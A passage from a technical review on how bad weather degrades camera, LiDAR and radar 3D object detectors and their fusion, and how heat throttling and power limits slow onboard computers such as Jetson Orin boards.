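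Training on bad-weather scans helps most when they match the weather the detector will face. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained PV-RCNN on clear, artificially snowy and real snowy scans, and found real snow the most useful for detection in snow. Li, Geng and colleagues found in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) that even detectors that add radar to LiDAR lose accuracy in types and severities of weather missing from their training data.

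### What filters can restore

Filters are meant to delete weather points before detection. Points on a solid surface have close neighbours, while a snowflake is usually isolated, so one family of filters removes points that are too far from their neighbours. The allowed gap has to grow with distance from the sensor, because points on real objects also spread out. Another family removes weak returns, since flakes and drops reflect little light. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) combines both cues. On WADS, the dataset behind WADS-3D, more than 90% of the points it removed were weather points, and it caught more than 90% of all weather points. *LIORNet* (2026) trains a network to remove snow without relying on hand-labelled examples.

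Accurate filtering does not guarantee better detection. Filtering raised the five detectors' average precision by 6.7 points on WADS-3D, where snow was dense, but made almost no difference on CADC. Yang and Bos conclude that detectors can handle moderate clutter without a filter. Filters may also remove real objects, since a distant pedestrian or a thin post can return a few weak, isolated points that look much like snow.

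The benefit of filtering nearly disappears in dense fog. Hahner and colleagues tested a filter that kept a point only if it was both the strongest and the last return of its pulse, which removes many mid-air points. The filter raised PV-RCNN's score from 46.0 to 46.2. Most of the loss evidently came from missing points, and a filter cannot recover an object whose return was too weak for the sensor to report.

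Some of those returns reached the receiver, and a sensor that saves the whole light curve would keep them. Ikeda and colleagues built their dataset to train and test software that looks for an object's faint peak behind the fog's larger one. Such software could not recover a return that had faded below the receiver's noise, and they have not yet reported how well it detects objects.

### Why radar passes through

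Like LiDAR, radar emits its own signal, but at a much longer wavelength, about 4 millimetres for the usual 77-gigahertz automotive type. Even a large fog droplet is 200 times smaller than that, and particles so much smaller than the signal's wavelength scatter very little of it. Raindrops can grow to a few millimetres, so heavy rain does weaken the signal.

Radar's long wavelength makes its images less sharp. The smallest angle at which an antenna can separate two objects is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is about 2.2 degrees, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, which is more than the width of a car. Ikeda and colleagues' LiDAR takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees horizontally, or every 9 centimetres at that distance.

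Radar measures speed directly, from the change in the frequency of the echo. This helps to separate moving objects, but it does not make up for the lack of detail on small ones. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on several classes, it scored 56.8 on cars across all weather, but 5.4 on pedestrians and 1.5 on bicycles. People and bicycles reflect radar weakly, the blurred echoes of larger objects can cover them, and the dataset contains few examples of either.

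## What combining cameras and LiDAR preserves and loses

Cameras and LiDAR mostly fail for different reasons. Darkness mainly affects cameras, and dark paint mainly affects LiDAR. A detector that uses both can find an object if either sensor still picks it up.

The benefit of combining cameras and LiDAR depends on how often both miss the same object. Suppose a camera detector misses 30% of pedestrians and a LiDAR detector misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). If the camera also misses every pedestrian that LiDAR misses, the pair misses 20%, no better than LiDAR alone. Fog makes shared misses more common because it hides distant objects from both sensors.

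Even when one sensor still shows an object clearly, a network that combines both may not detect it.

### What networks learn from clean data

Leaving out a constant, the first layer after BEVFusion stacks its camera and LiDAR maps computes

$$F = W_C F_C + W_L F_L$$

where *F<sub>C</sub>* and *F<sub>L</sub>* are the camera and LiDAR features and *W<sub>C</sub>* and *W<sub>L</sub>* are fixed weights. Training sets the weights on recordings in which both sensors usually work well. If snow adds an error *E* to the camera features, the layer's output changes by *W<sub>C</sub>E*, however good the LiDAR data is. Later layers could suppress the error, but clean training data gives them few examples of it.

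In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on clean nuScenes data and tested them with heavy artificial snow added to the camera images only. FUTR3D, which combines cameras and LiDAR, fell from 67.4 to 43.4 mAP although its LiDAR data was intact. BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 63.0, slightly below the 64.7 that its LiDAR-only version scores with no camera images.

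The same weakness appears when the LiDAR data is damaged. When Ding and colleagues narrowed the LiDAR's view from a full circle to 120 degrees and left all six cameras clean, BEVFusion scored 22.0, about a third of its score on clean data. That is roughly what it would score if it found nothing outside the LiDAR's view. The camera-only version scored 35.6, so the images contained information that the combined network failed to use. A BEVFusion model trained with narrowed LiDAR views scored 41.5 in the same test, which suggests that the failure came largely from training on clean data.

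### BEVFusion with one sensor occluded

Besides the camera lens-contamination test described earlier, Kumar and colleagues tested LiDAR alone and the two sensors combined. They simulated LiDAR occlusion by deleting random points, and they did not retrain the network to handle either the contamination or the occlusion.

| Input to BEVFusion | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only, clean | 35.6 | 41.2 |
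| Cameras only, partly blurred | 20.9 | 32.1 |
| LiDAR only, clean | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| LiDAR only, 90% of points deleted | 34.1 | 49.6 |
| Both, clean | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Both, cameras partly blurred | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| Both, 90% of LiDAR points deleted | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Blurring patches of the camera images lowers the combined network's mAP by 2.8, while deleting nine in ten LiDAR points lowers it by 18.4. The gap is partly because the LiDAR damage is more severe, but the network also depends more on LiDAR than on cameras. With clean data, adding cameras to LiDAR raises mAP by only 3.8, whereas adding LiDAR to cameras raises it by 32.9.

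The cameras become more valuable as the LiDAR data gets worse:

| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR only (mAP) | With clean cameras (mAP) | Gain from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 16.0 |

With 90% of the LiDAR returns missing, cameras and LiDAR together score about 15 points higher than either sensor alone. The few remaining returns probably supply distances that the cameras can only estimate.

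Randomly deleting LiDAR points is milder than real fog. Deleting 90% of them leaves a nearby car with 1,200 of its 12,000 points and a distant object with 10 of its 100. Real fog can remove every point from the distant object, and it adds false points near the sensor. Kumar and colleagues also kept one sensor clean in every combined test, so they did not measure performance with both sensors occluded.

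### MultiCorrupt and the first comparisons of fusion designs

Early robustness benchmarks often covered only one type of sensor, such as RoboBEV for cameras and Robo3D for LiDAR. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrupted both camera and LiDAR data from nuScenes and tested five detectors that combine them. Its ten corruptions include darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, motion blur, missing cameras, missing LiDAR points or beams, and misalignment between the sensors in space or time.

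Each corruption has three severities. Fog visibility, for example, is about 300, 150 or 50 metres, and snowfall is 5, 35 or 70 millimetres per hour. Hahner and colleagues' simulation adds the fog to the point cloud, and its settings are converted to produce matching fog in the images.

The benchmark's main measure, resistance ability, is the share of its clean NDS that a detector keeps, averaged over the three severities:

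$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{\text{NDS}_s}{\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table gives it as a percentage for five of the corruptions and for the average of all ten.

| Detector | Darkness | Missing cameras | Fog | Snow | Fewer LiDAR beams | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 94.8 | 97.4 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 86.5 |
| SparseFusion | 96.3 | 95.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 68.9 | 83.4 |
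| BEVFusion | 96.9 | 97.4 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| TransFusion | 98.8 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 92.9 | 84.2 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 65.5 | 79.5 |

BEVFusion and DeepInteraction have the same clean mAP, 68.7, but BEVFusion keeps 75% of its NDS in fog and DeepInteraction only 58%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this difference to DeepInteraction's design, which exchanges information between the sensors early and gives them equal importance, so damage to one affects the features of the other. TransFusion proposes candidate objects from LiDAR alone. It loses almost nothing when cameras fail but loses the most when LiDAR beams disappear.

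CMT keeps camera and LiDAR features more separate, and its developers randomly withheld one sensor's data during training. Either choice could explain its lead, but the five detectors differ in too many ways for the benchmark to isolate the cause. Beemelmanns and colleagues say that this training method needs further study.

### Choosing a sensor for each object

A distant pedestrian may return only a few laser points but still be visible in the image, while LiDAR may locate a nearby car in the same scene more accurately than the camera does. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) therefore chooses between the sensors separately for each candidate object, using a network with a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a branch that combines both.

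The network extracts features from the camera and LiDAR data and condenses them into one list of numbers that describes the overall conditions. During training, the researchers match this list to a short text about the scene, including its weather and time of day. On the road, the network infers the conditions from sensor data alone.

For each candidate object, it then projects the estimated position onto the images and the LiDAR map and collects the nearby features. A small router combines these features with the description of the scene and gives each branch a probability. The most probable branch produces the final box.

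Zhao and colleagues train the branches first, then the scene description and finally the router. To train the router, they damage or remove one sensor's data and label the branch the router should choose. Training everything at once lowered mAP on clean data from 71.1 to 65.7.

The mAP scores on clean and artificially damaged nuScenes data are:

| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | SARFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
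| Clean | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Snow | 62.8 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Rain | 66.1 | 62.6 | 69.7 |
| Fog | 54.1 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Strong sunlight | 64.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 |

SARFusion makes these gains without losing accuracy in clear weather, but the evidence that routing produced them is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues tested the network without its router only on clean data, where a single combined branch scored 70.7. The gain in fog may come partly from the damaged examples used in training. It is also surprisingly large. SARFusion lost only 1.9 points in fog, while the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint lost 15.5 and the camera-only detector DETR3D lost 6.8 in the same conditions.

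They report no running times. Both backbones have to process every frame before the router can choose, so sending an object to the camera branch does not avoid processing the LiDAR data.

### Ignoring the blocked parts of an image

Snow on a lens may hide only one side of the road. RAF, a method from Park and colleagues, estimates how reliable each small region of the image is. It adds a camera to an existing detector that combines LiDAR with 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

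Nobody has labelled the reliability of every image region, so Park and colleagues start from the three categories into which they sorted K-Radar's recordings: clean, partly blocked and fully blocked. They project LiDAR and radar features onto the image and train the network to make the corresponding camera features similar to them in clean images and dissimilar in fully blocked ones. Similarity then indicates which regions of a partly blocked image are usable. Because a small calibration error can shift the projection, the method searches a 5-by-5 window and keeps the best match.

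These similarities become training targets for a small network that estimates reliability from the image alone. On the road, the detector multiplies each camera feature by

$$0.2 + 0.8R$$

where *R* is the estimated reliability, from 0 to 1. A fully reliable feature passes unchanged, and a fully unreliable one keeps a fifth of its strength.

The RAF tests used data recorded in real weather from K-Radar, with a detector called L4DR as the base. The table gives average precision on cars, with predicted and true boxes compared as seen from above. "Ordinary camera fusion" means adding the camera without reliability estimates and training the whole network together.

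| Camera image | LiDAR and radar | Ordinary camera fusion | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

Ordinary fusion helps when the image is clean but hurts when it is blocked. RAF removes that harm and gains 3.7 points on partly blocked images. It scores 1.1 points below ordinary fusion on clean images by this measure, but 2.7 points above it by a stricter measure that also compares box heights.

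The method depends on the labelled images. Without reliability estimates, Park and colleagues' system had an overall score of 78.6. The score fell to 76.4 when they trained the estimates only to improve detection, and rose to 82.0 when they used the image labels and the window search.

Adding the camera roughly doubles the computation, with RAF needing 287 GFLOPs per frame compared with 140 for LiDAR and radar alone. Estimating reliability adds only about 2 of the extra GFLOPs, and the camera branch adds the rest. The processing rate drops from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second. At the lower rate, a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers 2.7 metres while the computer processes one frame.

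### Repairing the data before detection

Another option is to restore the damaged data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. The model starts from noise and produces a clean image in 10 steps, using the weather-damaged photograph as a guide. Other diffusion models may take 1,000 steps.

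The system, called DiffFusion, draws 2D boxes around objects in the restored image. It locates the same regions in the LiDAR scan, and another network fills in missing points, adding more where the scan is sparser. A final stage aligns the camera and LiDAR features before fusing them.

The new points are predicted from the shapes of objects in the training data. They can make a car with few points easier to recognise, but they do not measure where its surface is. The method must also find the object in the restored image first.

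He and colleagues built DiffFusion on a detector called Focals Conv-F and tested both on KITTI-C, an artificially damaged version of KITTI. DiffFusion raised average precision on cars from 41.3 to 60.3 in rain, from 44.6 to 73.4 in fog, and from 81.0 to 82.3 in strong sunlight. On clean data, precision fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.1.

On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, processing slowed from 6.2 to 4.3 frames per second, adding about 70 milliseconds per frame. KITTI uses only the front view, so restoring images from six cameras on a car would take considerably more computing.

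### Simulated weather and real weather

He and colleagues also tested the detectors, without retraining, on 442 scenes of real fog from Seeing Through Fog, the dataset that Hahner and colleagues used. The ranking changed sharply:

| Detector | Sensors | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| DiffFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 73.4 | 31.9 |
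| PointPillars | LiDAR | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| Focals Conv-F | Camera and LiDAR | 44.6 | 4.3 |

PV-RCNN fell from first to fourth, and DiffFusion led SECOND, which does no restoration, by only 1.4 points. The real scenes also came from different LiDAR sensors and different roads, so fog does not explain all of the drop. When Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on clear scenes from the same dataset as the fog scenes, it scored 46.0 in dense fog. Unfamiliar sensors and surroundings may therefore have contributed as much to the drop as the weather did.

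Researchers have disagreed about how far simulated results carry over to real conditions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reported that detectors that did better on artificially damaged images also did better in real rain, snow and fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared many networks that label every pixel in an image. The correlation between their scores on simulated and real images, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, was 0.76 overall, but it was 0.87 for snow and only 0.35 for fog. Scores on images with artificially changed brightness had a correlation of 0.27 with scores on real night images.

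A high correlation helps engineers choose between networks, but not estimate how many pedestrians the chosen network will miss, because a test with simulated snow that is far too mild could still rank the networks correctly.

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the severity of real and simulated weather. They recorded snow and fog around Beijing, then applied published simulations, including MultiCorrupt's, to clear recordings from the same vehicle. SMOKE, a camera-only detector trained on clear data, scored 7.9 on cars in real fog and between 22.7 and 30.6 in simulated fog. It scored 38.8 when the simulation left the images unchanged. The simulated fog therefore appears too mild for cameras, although the real and simulated scenes showed different traffic.

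PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, scored 54.1 in real light snow and no more than 33.2 in simulated light snow. This gap cannot show that the simulated snow is too harsh, because PointPillars also scored 33.2 when the simulation brightened only the images and left the point cloud unchanged. The scenes chosen for simulation were evidently harder for LiDAR to begin with.

A simulation can also favour one sensor by not modelling how weather affects it. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bad weather mainly affects the cameras, while LiDAR and radar remain idealised. A fused detector tested there therefore always has clean LiDAR data. The paper adds simulated fog to the LiDAR data to make the test more realistic.

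The evidence is stronger for using simulated weather as extra training data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* found that artificial snow improved a LiDAR detector most when the training data also included real snow.

### When both sensors degrade

Fog and snow usually affect both sensors together. Ding and colleagues damaged each sensor separately and then both at the same severity. BEVFusion, with a clean mAP of 68.5, scored:

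| Heavy simulated damage | LiDAR damaged | Cameras damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Motion blur | 57.6 | 64.2 | 50.8 |

Damaging both sensors lowers the score by more than the two separate losses combined. In snow, damaging the LiDAR lowers it by 3.7 points and damaging the cameras lowers it by 5.5, a total of 9.2, but damaging both lowers it by 12.1. Each sensor had been compensating for some of the other's errors. Tests that damage one sensor at a time therefore underestimate the harm from weather that affects both.

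Ding and colleagues' network separates the features that both sensors share from those unique to each, then weights three combinations of them by estimated reliability. With both sensors damaged, it scored 63.9 in fog and 58.4 in snow, beating BEVFusion by 5.0 points in fog but only 2.0 in snow.

On K-Radar's recordings of real heavy snow, L4DR scored 53.8 with LiDAR and radar, 53.2 with ordinary camera fusion and 60.4 with RAF. The RAF version scored 82.0 in normal weather, so even the best version scored more than 20 points lower in heavy snow.

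As with the earlier K-Radar scores, differences between the scenes may explain some of that drop. On K-Radar's fully blocked images, RAF and the detector without a camera both scored 59.0. RAF kept the useless images from lowering its score, but it could not recover cars that the LiDAR and radar had missed.

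## How heat slows an onboard computer

Nearly all the electrical power a chip draws turns into heat. If the cooling cannot carry the heat away fast enough, the chip warms up until it throttles, lowering its clock speed to draw less power. The same model then takes longer to produce its results.

### Why a slower clock draws less power

The clock sets how many steps a chip performs each second. At each step, circuits charge and discharge, which takes a power of roughly

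$$P = C\,V^{2} f$$

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency, and *C* depends on the chip and on how many of its circuits are active. A faster clock gives transistors less time to switch, so it needs a higher voltage. Slowing the clock lets the chip lower the voltage too, so power falls by a larger percentage than clock speed. Slowing the clock by 20% and lowering the voltage by 10% reduces this power by 35%.

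Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. Even cool chips use it constantly to save power when there is little work. On the Jetson Orin boards, a family of small computers for robots and other machines, software requests a clock speed and the hardware keeps the voltage high enough for it, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*.

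Transistors also leak some current when they are not switching, and they leak more when hot. A warm chip therefore draws extra power for the same work, which warms it further. In *Hot Under the Hood*, Ahmadi, Abdelhafez and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect on an older board, the Jetson TX2. They ran seven image-classification networks in a chamber at 25 and 70 °C, with the fan at full speed and the clocks fixed. Power rose by about 20% on average and by 38% in the worst case. Run time rose by only 2.6% on average and 5% at most, because the researchers kept the chip below 82 °C, the temperature at which it starts to throttle.

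Even a slowdown of a few per cent can matter when a deadline is tight. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried NeuOS, a program that looks for the clock settings that use the least energy while meeting a deadline. They gave it measurements taken at 25 °C and ran it at 70 °C with a 20-millisecond deadline. Each of the four networks they plotted missed the deadline several times in 20 runs.

### How fast a chip heats up

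The simplest thermal model treats the chip and its cooler as one object with a single temperature. Under a constant load, that temperature settles at

$$T_{\text{steady}} = T_{\text{amb}} + R\,P$$

where *T*<sub>amb</sub> is the air temperature, *P* the power and *R* the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which each watt warms the chip above the air. Better cooling means a lower *R*. Starting from a temperature *T*<sub>0</sub>, the chip approaches the steady temperature as

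$$T(t) = T_{\text{steady}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{steady}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The time constant τ is the time the chip takes to cover 63% of the remaining difference.

Suppose *R* is 2 °C per watt, τ is 30 seconds and the air is at 45 °C. A chip that idles at 5 watts sits at 55 °C. When a detector starts and raises the power to 25 watts, the chip heads for 95 °C. If its limit is 90 °C, it reaches the limit after 30 × ln 8, or about 62 seconds. Other air temperatures give very different results for the same chip and detector:

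| Air | Idle chip | Steady temperature at 25 W | Time to reach 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 45 °C | 85 °C | Never |
| 40 °C | 50 °C | 90 °C | Approaches it but never crosses |
| 45 °C | 55 °C | 95 °C | 62 s |
| 50 °C | 60 °C | 100 °C | 42 s |
| 55 °C | 65 °C | 105 °C | 29 s |

A one-minute speed test in 45 °C air would end just before the slowdown began, and in an air-conditioned laboratory the slowdown would never begin. Leakage increases the chip's power use as it heats up. If this added 20%, as it did on the TX2, the chip in 45 °C air would heat up toward 105 °C instead of 95 °C.

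To stay at 90 °C in 45 °C air, the chip has to cut its power from 25 watts to 22.5. If the 5 watts of idle power stay the same, the other 20 must fall to 17.5. The clock has to slow by about 4% if the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock speed, but by 12.5% if the voltage is already at its minimum.

NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Series Thermal Design Guide* (2022) uses the steady-temperature formula to choose a heat sink for the largest Orin board. In its example, the board draws 50 watts in 50 °C air and the chip must stay at 97 °C, which allows a total thermal resistance of 0.94 °C per watt. The board accounts for 0.36, so the heat sink may add no more than 0.58. These figures assume that the work is spread evenly over the chip. When it is concentrated in one small area, the board's resistance rises to 0.77, and the same heat sink can handle only about 35 watts. NVIDIA considers such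 uneven workloads unusual.

### Throttling and shutdown temperatures

The Orin boards respond to rising temperature in four stages. NVIDIA sets them higher on the industrial version of the AGX Orin:

| Response | Standard Orin boards | Industrial AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|
| Software slows the clocks | 99 °C | 112 °C |
| Hardware slows the clocks | 103 °C | 116 °C |
| Software shuts the system down | 104.5 °C | 117.5 °C |
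| Hardware shuts the system down | 105 °C | 118 °C |

At the first threshold, software starts checking the temperature at regular intervals and calculates how much to limit clock speeds. The sensors can be wrong by 3 °C in either direction, so a chip may throttle at a true temperature of 96 °C.

Hardware throttling is a last resort and far harsher. NVIDIA lists three levels, which cut the clock speed by 50%, 75% or 87.5%. A network whose speed depends entirely on the clock would take two, four or eight times as long to run. If the chip keeps heating up, the operating system tries to save its data and shut down cleanly before the hardware forces a shutdown half a degree higher.

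A chip that slowed down at 90 °C and sped up just below it would switch back and forth continually. Designers can prevent this with hysteresis, a gap between the temperatures at which a response starts and stops. Suppose the chip in the worked example drops to 15 watts at 90 °C and returns to full power at 80 °C. It then alternates between 33 seconds at reduced speed and 33 seconds at full speed. Every missed deadline might fall in the slow half, but the detector's average latency would not show this.

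NVIDIA's sample settings for the Orin's graphics processor have no such gap at the throttling threshold. The software instead adjusts the clock limits gradually, and stops throttling only when the chip's temperature is below the threshold and the calculated amount of throttling has returned to zero.

### Which boards throttled

Several research groups have run neural networks on small boards long enough to see whether the boards throttle. Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni (2020), in *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference*, classified images on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, tested the newer Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano with a model that answers questions about images. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, ran a language model on an AGX Orin in a heated chamber.

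| Board and processor | Air and cooling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B, CPU | 27–29 °C, no fan | Throttled after 50 s; 16 frames per second fell to 10 |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, CPU | 27–29 °C, fan | No throttling |
| Raspberry Pi 5, CPU | 20 °C, fan | Throttled after 14–17 min; speed fell by 24% |
| Raspberry Pi 5, separate accelerator | 20 °C, fan | Stayed near 54 °C; no throttling |
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 20 °C, fan | Stayed at or below 65 °C |
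| Jetson AGX Orin | 48 °C chamber | First throttled after 22 min, at 98.6 °C |

A detector that takes 80 milliseconds would take 105 milliseconds after a 24% loss of speed. That would be too slow for the car in the earlier example, which travels at 40 kilometres per hour and corrects its course every metre, or about every 90 milliseconds.

Cooling explains the difference between the first two rows. The fan on the Pi 4B switched on at 75 °C and off at 65 °C, which kept the chip below its 80 °C limit with all five networks while running only 33% to 65% of the time. Benoit-Cattin and colleagues tested the Pi outdoors without the fan and found that it was 19% to 28% slower in 36 °C air than in 22 °C air, depending on the network and software.

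The Pi 5 throttled in a cool room with its official cooler running, while the Orin Nano drew more power and stayed about 20 °C cooler. Each chip's temperature rise above the room, divided by the power of the whole board, was roughly 7 °C per watt for the Pi and 3 °C per watt for the Orin Nano. The accelerator let the Pi do the same job with about 30% less power. It also left the main processor little to do, so a separate chip produced much of the heat.

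The AGX Orin has far better cooling than a Pi, but the air around it was at 48 °C. By the thermal model, the same load in a 20 °C room would have left it 28 °C cooler, at about 71 °C, if the fan ran at the same speed. The first slowdown was a mild 6.7% cut to the graphics processor's clock. The CPU's clock fell by 3.5% a minute and a half later, and further cuts followed. Between 45 and 150 minutes, the wait for the first word of an answer averaged 2.4 times its baseline, while each later word took only 1.1 times as long as at baseline. Liao and colleagues describe the generation of later words as limited by memory speed, so slower processor clocks probably affect it less. None of these tests ran a 3D detector, whose slowdown would depend on how it divides its time between computing and moving data.

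The long delays before throttling also show a weakness in the one-node model. The uncooled Pi 4B reached its limit in 50 seconds but took about 1,000 seconds to settle at its final speed, and no single time constant fits both times. The silicon warms quickly, while the board, heat sink and surrounding air warm slowly, so an accurate model needs a separate resistance and time constant for each.

Parts of a chip also warm one another. When Lu and colleagues loaded only the Orin's graphics processor, the CPU warmed by 0.86 °C for every 1 °C rise in the graphics processor. When they loaded only the CPU, the graphics processor warmed by 0.72 °C for every 1 °C rise in the CPU. A route planner that runs entirely on the CPU can therefore push the detector's processor towards its temperature limit.

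Vehicles can be much hotter than these test rooms. Lu and colleagues cite temperatures of 61 to 80 °C inside vehicles parked in direct sun, and note that autonomous vehicles often carry their computers in the boot. In the worked example, 80 °C air would let the chip draw only 5 watts, its idle power, before it reached 90 °C. In a three-hour test of heat building up in a vehicle's boot, Lu and colleagues kept an AGX Orin near 96 °C, just below its throttling threshold, using software that forecasts the temperature and chooses clock speeds in advance. The board kept working without growing delays, but its CPU ran at about 65% of full speed and its graphics processor at about 40%.

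### Software faults when the clock changes

A changing clock speed might also cause software to fail. *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents ThermalGuardian, a tool that looks for such failures in PaddleInference and TensorRT. These frameworks run neural networks in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.

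ThermalGuardian simulates temperature changes instead of physically heating or cooling the hardware. Running on a desktop workstation with an RTX 4090D graphics card, it calculated temperatures between −40 and 90 °C from the one-node model, with a time constant of 67 seconds, and adjusted the card's clock speed to match. The clock ran 5% faster than normal at the coldest simulated temperature and 15% slower at the hottest. Meanwhile, the tool generated altered versions of driving networks and compared their outputs with those from ordinary desktop software.

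In 24 hours the tool found 18 crashes and 3 cases of invalid numbers in the output. Developers of the two programs have confirmed 15 of these 21 faults. Zou and colleagues attribute 11 to temperature: 2 to delays, 3 to clock errors, 3 to faulty arithmetic and 3 to running out of memory. The other 10 had ordinary causes, such as unsupported functions. Another 24-hour run without the simulated temperature changes found only 2 crashes and no invalid numbers. This suggests that the changing clock mattered, although the tool chooses its test networks partly at random and the comparison appears to rest on one run of each version.

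Delays are a plausible cause of the two faults attributed to them. In one, a slow TensorRT operation exceeded the system's maximum waiting time, and the system stopped it. Throttling can evidently prevent a result from being produced, as well as delay it.

The explanation for the invalid numbers is much weaker. Zou and colleagues argue that at a lower frequency, an addition may fail to carry all its digits within one clock cycle, which cuts off part of the result. But lowering the frequency from 2 to 1.7 gigahertz lengthens each cycle from 0.50 to 0.59 nanoseconds, which gives the circuit more time to finish. Correctly working digital logic gives the same result at both speeds, only later at the lower one. Arithmetic errors become likely when the clock is too fast for the voltage. Heat can also disturb a circuit by slowing its transistors, but this experiment did not heat the card.

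Software that depends on timing is a more likely cause. One part of a program may read a value before another has finished writing it, an error that appears only at certain speeds. TensorRT also times several versions of an operation when it prepares a network and keeps the fastest. A different clock speed may change which version it keeps, and that version may round numbers differently or need more memory. Rerunning each failing network at several fixed clock speeds, with the same version of every operation, would help separate these causes.

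### Liquid-cooled computers in road vehicles

The boards in these tests pass their heat to the air through a heat sink. A liquid-cooled driving computer instead pumps coolant through a metal plate pressed against its chips and then through a radiator. In the thermal model, the coolant temperature replaces the air temperature, and the thermal resistance is far lower. With coolant at 50 °C and a resistance of 0.1 °C per watt, a 300-watt computer would settle at 80 °C.

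The coolant also stores a lot of heat. If the radiator stopped working, 300 watts would warm 5 litres of coolant by only about 1 °C a minute, which gives a car time to pull over. A failed pump is more urgent, because the small amount of liquid in the plate heats up quickly. The times to throttling measured on small boards are therefore a poor guide to liquid-cooled vehicles. Comparable figures would require records of clock speed and coolant temperature on long, hot drives.

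NVIDIA also configures its automotive chips differently from its Jetson boards. *Thermal Management*, a page from NVIDIA's 2026 guide to its DriveOS vehicle software, states that safety builds do not support hardware thermal throttling. That rules out the sudden cuts of 50% or more, but the page does not mention gradual slowing by software. NVIDIA's *Configuring Thermal Shutdown* lists a shutdown limit of 125 °C for the automotive Orin and 115 °C for its successor, Thor, but notes that the limit varies between platforms.

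By default, however, neither chip shuts itself down at its temperature limit. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown*, the chip only notifies a separate Hardware Safety Manager, though engineers can restore the automatic shutdown by removing one setting. The default presumably gives the vehicle a chance to stop safely before it loses its perception software.

Other automotive chips may still slow down. Texas Instruments' *Thermal Zones and Trip Points* (2025), written for its TDA4VL-Q1 vehicle processor, gives lowering the CPU frequency as an example of how software can respond to overheating. Whether a car's computer throttles therefore depends on how its maker configures and cools the chip.

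## How energy limits and shared processors make detections late

A chip that stays cool can still deliver detections late. Engineers may cap its power to save the battery, and other driving software may be using the processor when the detector needs it. In both cases the detector has less computing power available, but a fixed model still needs the same amount of computation, so it takes longer to run.

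### What a power mode changes

Many small boards let software choose between preset power modes. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin has modes of 15, 30 and 50 watts, and one without a cap. A lower mode switches off some processor cores and limits the clock speed of the rest. Unlike throttling, which begins only when the chip gets hot, these limits apply at any temperature. Researchers can also use the modes to easily test a network with less computing power, and Wu and colleagues timed SWAN in several of them.

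A lower-power mode slows some parts of a detector more than others. Suppose a detector takes 80 milliseconds per frame in a 50-watt mode, with 60 spent on arithmetic and 20 on moving data. If a 30-watt mode halves the graphics processor's clock but leaves the memory speed unchanged, the arithmetic takes 120 milliseconds and the whole frame takes 140.

If the board draws its full power allowance in both modes, each frame takes 4.0 joules in the fast mode and 4.2 in the slow one. The slow mode drains the battery less per minute only because it processes 7 frames a second instead of 12.5.

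### What a computer costs in range

A driving computer draws about the same power at any road speed, so it uses more energy per kilometre when the car moves slowly. For an electric car that needs *e* kilowatt-hours per kilometre to move at speed *v*, a computer drawing *P* kilowatts reduces the range by

$$\text{lost share} = \frac{P}{P + e\,v}$$

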